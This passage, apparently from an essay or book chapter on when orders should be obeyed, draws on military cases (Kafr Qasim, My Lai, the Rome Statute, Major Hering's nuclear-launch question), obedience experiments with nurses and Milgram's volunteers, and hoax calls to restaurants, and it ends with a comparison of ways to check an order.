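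An Israeli military court drew the line differently after a massacre at the village of Kafr Qasim. On 29 October 1956, the first day of the Suez war, the army brought forward the curfew in several Arab villages to five in the afternoon. Many villagers were at work and did not know. A battalion commander ordered his border police to shoot anyone outside after that time, and at Kafr Qasim they killed nearly fifty men, women and children coming home. Platoon commanders at other villages had the same order but let people through.

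In 1958 the court convicted eight of the men, who were all free within a few years. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that soldiers must refuse an order when its unlawfulness flies over it like a black flag. He meant unlawfulness that would be obvious to anyone whose eye was not blind and whose heart was not stony or corrupt, rather than a defect that only a lawyer would notice.

Halevy's test resembles Raz's idea of a clear mistake, which people can notice without reviewing the authority's reasoning. It also shares the weakness of Adams's content test, because a callous man may not recognize that an order is plainly unlawful. The law can still punish him, since the test is what an ordinary person would have recognized. American courts applied a similar standard to Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. Calley said that he had orders,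 but the Court of Military Appeals upheld his conviction in 1973, ruling that a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that such an order was unlawful.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows superior orders as a defence only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The person had a legal duty to obey the government or superior.
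2. The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence applies only to war crimes. A soldier who knows that an order is unlawful cannot use the defence, even if nobody else could have told.

Kutz gives two examples of how such a rule works. A soldier must refuse to shell a building he knows is in use as a hospital. If his officers say a former hospital now holds weapons, he should normally obey, unless he has reason to think the intelligence is false. Kutz thinks Renzo's presumption works well in these cases because armies can teach soldiers fairly clear rules about hospitals. Armies have no equally clear rules about which wars are just, and powerful states prefer not to have them.

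In a doubtful case, the law also gives soldiers a strong incentive to obey. Under the American *Manual for Courts-Martial*, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates disobey at their peril. A soldier who wrongly obeys an order that is not obviously unlawful will usually have a defence, but one who wrongly refuses may go to prison. Armies need a rule like this to function, but it does not consider how much each mistake would harm other people.

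### The American dispute over refusing orders

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies released a video telling people still serving that they could, and must, refuse illegal orders. This was a fair statement of the law, but the video did not name any order to refuse. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death.

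At the time, American forces were attacking boats that the government said were carrying drugs. Whether the campaign was lawful depended largely on whether the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many outside experts said it was not, while the government relied on a secret legal opinion from the Justice Department. A sailor with doubts would have found it hard to call the orders manifestly unlawful.

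Ten days after the video, the *Washington Post* reported that in the first attack, on 2 September, a second strike had killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The White House said the strike was lawful. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order.

The government acted against the people in the video. The Pentagon investigated Senator Mark Kelly, who is still subject to military law as a retired navy captain. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, censured him and began proceedings that could reduce his rank and pension. Kelly sued. In February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the six lawmakers, and two days later Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the action against Kelly. Leon held that it probably violated Kelly's freedom of speech, because no court had applied the limits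 on serving soldiers' speech to retired soldiers. The government appealed. The case concerned whether Kelly could publicly remind soldiers of the rule, so the judge did not have to decide which orders they should refuse.

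## A telephone order to a nurse and a missile officer's question: identity and trustworthiness

Maria, the sergeant, knew that her order came from her government, but a nurse who answers the telephone on a night shift may have only a stranger's word that he is a doctor. In 1966 the American psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment that used such a call to test whether nurses would obey an order that broke hospital rules and could harm a patient.

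### The call from "Dr Smith"

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith, from the psychiatry department, rang 22 nurses on night duty. He asked each one to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. He then told the nurse to give 20 milligrams to a patient, Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived, in about ten minutes.

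The researchers had invented Astroten, and the pills were harmless. A hidden observer stopped each nurse who set off towards the patient with the medicine. The observer also ended the trial if the nurse began to contact another professional, or after ten minutes.

The nurses had four grounds for refusing:

1. They had never met the caller and could not confirm who he was.
2. Hospital rules did not let them give medicine on a telephone order.
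3. The drug was not on the ward's stock list.
4. The dose was twice the maximum on the label.

A nurse needed no special knowledge of medicine or ethics to notice any of these, but 21 of the 22 were ready to give the dose. Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses at another hospital, 21 of them students, and asked what they would do. All the students and 10 of the 12 graduates said they would refuse. The comparison is rough because most of these nurses were still in training and none had an impatient doctor on the line. Even so, it suggests that people who are sure they would catch a bad order may be wrong.

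When the researchers interviewed the 21 nurses who had complied, about half had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they had no judgement of their own to override. The others had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Their assumption is an everyday version of the fallibility argument, but it gave them no reason to trust Dr Smith without some reason to think he was a doctor.

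The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if anyone refused, so a call like Dr Smith's did not seem unusual. British nurses of the period faced similar pressure. *Whistle-blowing and duty of candour in the National Health Service* reports that their superiors could discipline them for querying an instruction.

### A familiar drug and colleagues to ask

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. They had a caller order 18 hospital nurses to give an overdose, but he used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, and the drug was Valium, which they also knew. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

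Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from their study which change mattered most. But the doctor's name probably doesn't explain the refusals, since it gave the nurses more reason to trust the caller than Hofling's nurses had. A nurse who knows Valium can recognise a dangerous dose whoever orders it, and a colleague can confirm that the dose is unusual. The nurses could therefore protect the patient without finding out whether the caller was an impostor or a real doctor making a mistake.

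Working with colleagues does not always stop people from following a wrong order. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, in which 48 hospital teams practised reviving a child. An actor playing a senior doctor gave each team an incorrect drug order, and 24 followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically.

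For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking each to recall the last time they had obeyed or refused an order they thought might harm a patient. According to JoVE's *Obedience*, the nurses who refused felt more personally responsible than those who obeyed. That may be why they refused, but people may also like to remember standing up to a doctor as a responsible decision.

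### The hoax calls to restaurants

From 1994 to 2004, a caller pretending to be a police officer persuaded restaurant staff in many American states to search and abuse employees or others he accused of wrongdoing. Dawahare, in *Kentucky Court of Appeals Upholds $6 Million Verdict*, reports more than 30 of these hoaxes at McDonald's restaurants alone.

The best-known call went to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. The caller told an assistant manager that an 18-year-old employee had stolen from a customer, and the assistant manager and her boyfriend followed his orders. WHAS11, a Louisville television station, reports that the caller was using a pay phone in Florida, more than 600 miles away.

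The assistant manager could have exposed the caller by hanging up and ringing the local police station. After a maintenance worker refused to take part, she eventually rang her own boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and found that her boss had been asleep.

She could also have refused without finding out who was calling. Even a real police officer has no right to order a restaurant manager to do what this man demanded, so the order failed the fifth condition for justified obedience, that the source has the right to decide the matter.

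The employee later sued the company. QSRweb's *McDonald's strip-search victim has $6.1 million verdict upheld* (2009) reports that the appeal court found the company's legal department knew about the hoax calls but had neither warned nor trained restaurant staff. An assistant manager who has heard of a dozen such calls has good reason to suspect the next one. Without that knowledge, she must think of the possibility herself while a supposed policeman gives her orders. ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006) reports that the charges against the man tried in Kentucky included impersonating a police officer. The jury acquitted him, so the trial did not establish who had made the call.

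### Rival authorities in Milgram's experiments

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. Volunteers believed they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told them to give a man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the learner was working for Milgram.

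Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, some of which changed who gave the orders or set one authority against another. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results from his archives.

| Who gave the orders | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| One experimenter | 25 of 40 |
| Two experimenters, one saying continue and the other saying stop | 4 of 20 |
| Two experimenters, one of whom took the learner's place | 13 of 20 |
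| A supposed fellow volunteer whom the experimenter had put in charge | 11 of 20 |
| A supposed fellow volunteer who only suggested the shocks | 4 of 20 |
| The learner said continue, and the experimenter said stop | 0 of 20 |

When the two experimenters disagreed, most volunteers stopped. This would have been a reasonable response to the fallibility argument, because a volunteer who thinks experimenters know best cannot follow both. But when the second experimenter took the learner's place, about as many volunteers went to 450 volts as in the ordinary version, so he seems to have lost most of his influence.

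Haslam and colleagues think the figure for the fellow volunteer's suggestions was low mainly because nobody gave a direct order. They doubt the common claim that it proves an authority must seem legitimate before others will obey, because more than half of the volunteers obeyed a fellow volunteer who was in charge. However, each of these versions had only 20 volunteers, and Haslam and colleagues warn that their own result on legitimacy may be unreliable.

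Psychologists also disagree about whether the volunteers were obeying at all. Many seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press them to continue. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* disputes that the volunteers obeyed blindly. A rival explanation, called engaged followership, is that they cooperated because they believed in the study's scientific purpose.

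Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested this account online. In their first two studies, people followed harmful instructions for longer if they thought they were advancing neuroscience rather than social science, but the difference did not appear in the third. In a separate experiment, *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* asked 70 people who had obeyed orders to give shocks why they did so, and 31 mentioned science. If engaged followership is right, many of Milgram's volunteers used their own judgement to decide that scientists deserved their trust.

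All these studies are about how people behave, not about what they would be justified in doing. A nurse who refused Dr Smith's order would have been justified even if every other nurse in the country had obeyed it. The studies can help estimate how often people notice that an order is false or dangerous, which a hospital or an army needs to know before it relies on them to do so.

### Major Hering's question

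In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* describes him asking his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. President Nixon was seriously depressed about the Watergate scandal at the time. Hering said he had assumed there were checks to stop one man from launching the weapons on a whim.

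The Air Force took him off the course. A board of inquiry decided that he did not need to know the answer to do his job, and the Air Force discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) calls this a question without a good answer, and also asks how a missile crew can know that an order is lawful and legitimate as well as sane. Part of the question can be answered, because launch crews can check whether an order is authentic. In general terms, the president uses a code to prove his identity to military commanders, who send the crews a coded message to compare with codes they already hold. A match is strong evidence that the order came through the proper channel and that nobody has altered it.

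This authentication identifies the source of an order far better than any test available to the man of God at Bethel. But a president has the same codes when he is drunk, deluded or acting on a false warning. Authentication can therefore make an officer almost certain of the second condition, that the order came from the supposed source, but it is no evidence for the third, that the source is good and well informed.

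The order itself may be evidence against the president's judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year that a president is dangerously unfit. An unfit president has a 1 in 10 chance of ordering a launch that year, and a fit one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. On an ordinary morning, Hering could be 99.9 per cent sure that the president was fit. If a genuine launch order then arrived, he should be only about 50 per cent sure. If he also knew that a major war had begun, and that this raised a fit president's chance of ordering a launch to 1 in 100, he should be about 99 per cent sure. He would therefore learn more about the president's judgement from the news than from the code.

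### The case for a launch officer not asking

Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that an attack will bring retaliation. If officers might refuse to launch until they were satisfied about the president's state of mind, an enemy could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. There would also be little time to satisfy them, because a missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour and the president would have only part of that time to decide.

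Civilian control is a further reason, because missile crews, unlike the president, are not elected. An officer allowed to block an order because he doubts the president's judgement might also block one because he dislikes the president's policies. Many countries have suffered under soldiers who decided they knew better than the elected government.

A launch officer also knows very little. Hofling's nurses could read the maximum dose on the label, but the officer cannot learn from a coded order why the president wants to launch or what intelligence he has seen. The officer cannot tell a good order from a bad one by how horrific it is, because any launch would kill huge numbers of people. The fallibility argument is strongest here, since a sane president with a room full of advisers would be much better informed than two officers underground.

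Kurtz (2024), in *Worried About POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, defends the present system against critics who fear that an unstable president could order an attack and an intimidated military would do nothing to stop it. Kurtz argues that people can count on the integrity of the armed forces. But that integrity protects people from a deranged president only if someone in the chain of command is willing to question an order.

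### The case for asking

At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017), Senator Ben Cardin said that people in Maryland kept asking him whether the president could really order a nuclear attack without any controls. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, testified that the military could refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen if a commander told the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

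A launch officer has an even harder time recognising an illegal order. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but whether a nuclear strike is lawful depends on its target and the reasons for it, which the crew may not know. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution and, unlike enlisted soldiers, do not swear to obey the president. Military law still requires them to obey lawful orders, and they cannot tell from the oath which launch orders are lawful.

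The argument from speed also has limits. It applies when enemy missiles are on their way, but a president who suddenly decides to attack a country at peace could wait a day without leaving his own country defenceless. However, the crew may not know which situation they are in.

Hering asked his question in a classroom, where it could not delay a launch. He could have been satisfied to learn that someone able to judge the president's condition had to agree to a launch, without examining the president himself. An officer who knows so little about an order has all the more reason to find out beforehand whether anyone else will check it.

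If the answer were that nobody had, refusing at the last moment would still be a poor safeguard. If one crew in ten refused to launch, at least nine-tenths of the missiles would still fly. That would deter most enemies, but it would also let an insane president destroy a country. A refusal by the one commander who passes the order on could stop all of the missiles. It could also stop a justified retaliation, so a great deal would depend on that commander's judgement.

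### Five ways to check an order

The table lists ways hospitals, restaurants and missile forces can check orders, and which of the five conditions for justified obedience each check tests.

| Check | Conditions it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back | Command issued, source | A genuine caller may have bad judgement |
| A second person's consent | Source's judgement, understanding, remit | The second person may simply trust the first |
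| Asking for reasons | Source's judgement, understanding, remit | A dishonest or deluded person may give convincing reasons |
| Delay | None directly, but allows time for the other checks | Waiting can be fatal in an emergency |
| Appeal to someone independent | Source's judgement, remit | That person needs the power to stop the order |

#### Calling back

Anyone who calls back to check an order needs to find the number themselves, since an impostor can give them one that an accomplice will answer. A nurse who rang the psychiatry department through the hospital switchboard could have learned that it had no Dr Smith. If there had been a Dr Smith, the call would have confirmed his identity, but not that the dose he ordered was right.

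Reading an order back to the person who gave it is a different check. It tests the fourth condition, because the doctor can correct a nurse who has misheard. *Dosage mix-up leads to an overdose and $2.25 million in damages* cites a hospital accreditor's recommendation that staff always repeat orders to the doctor. But repeating an order may not catch the doctor's own mistake. In a case from Stanford Health Care's *Patient Safety Lessons Learned*, a doctor mistakenly ordered ten times the normal dose of a drug for low blood pressure, and the nurse repeated the order correctly and gave the drug. The patient's blood pressure shot up, but there was no lasting harm.

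#### A second person's consent

*ED nurses cut drug errors by ‘speaking up for safety’* describes a new nurse in an emergency department who refused to give a dose. The doctor asked another nurse to give it, but her colleagues refused for the same reason. The doctor then agreed to half the dose, which was enough to relieve the patient's pain.

The second person helps most if they check the order for themselves. If two nurses each independently notice 70 per cent of dangerous orders, together they will miss 9 in 100, compared with 30 if the second nurse signs whatever the first has accepted. The National Academies Press describes a pharmacist who misread an order for a baby's medicine and prepared ten times the right dose. Nobody at the pharmacy caught the mistake because it had no consistent procedure for independent double-checking.

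Missile crews already need two officers to launch. This prevents one rogue officer from acting alone, but both officers read the same message and know equally little about the president. A second person could answer Hering's question only if they could speak to the president and knew why he wanted to launch. James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, reportedly tried to become that person in 1974 by telling commanders to check any unusual White House orders with him, though he had no clear legal right to do so. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would require Congress to declare war before a president could use nuclear weapons first.

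#### Asking for reasons

If a doctor explains why a patient needs an unusually high dose, the nurse may see that the dose is right, or the doctor may notice a mistake while explaining it. But an incorrect explanation can also reassure people. AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, describes a nurse who gave an 8-kilogram baby an overdose of an antibiotic and then raised it with the emergency doctor. The doctor said the medicines involved were essentially equivalent, and the nurse took the matter no further.

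The nurse could have checked that answer against a drug handbook or asked a pharmacist. *Curious nurse discipline case is a win for nursing profession*, from the Washington State Nurses Association (WSNA), advises nurses to base a refusal on evidence and the standard of care, not on a difference of opinion. A launch crew has no equivalent of the handbook. If a president told them that an enemy was about to attack, they would have to take his word for that too.

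#### Delay

Dr Smith said he would arrive in about ten minutes. A nurse who waited would have broken no rule and could have seen whether anyone came. Impostors often claim to be in a hurry because a short wait may expose them, but doctors sometimes have to hurry too, and a patient whose heart has stopped cannot wait ten minutes. A nurse should therefore consider how a delay would affect the patient, not only how urgent the caller sounds.

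For a missile force, the rule could require a second person's agreement before a president strikes first, but not before a president retaliates. This would preserve most of the deterrent, but it wouldn't protect the country if the president or a warning system mistakenly reported an attack.

#### Appeal to someone independent

WSNA also advises nurses to call a risk manager or safety officer, and to write down what they have been asked to do and why they object. The manager or officer can judge the order without having to work under the doctor the next day. The Twenty-fifth Amendment provides a similar procedure for U.S. presidents. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to do the job, and the vice president then takes over. They could use it if a president's mind failed over several weeks, but probably not in the minutes between a launch order and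 a launch.

People also have to feel able to use such procedures. AHRQ PSNet's *Resolving human conflicts when questions about the safety of medical orders arise* (2018) summarises an article on how often hospital staff keep concerns about drug safety to themselves. Hering took his concern to an Air Force instructor and then to an Air Force board, and he lost his career, which gave other trainees with doubts about the president's sanity good reason to keep quiet.
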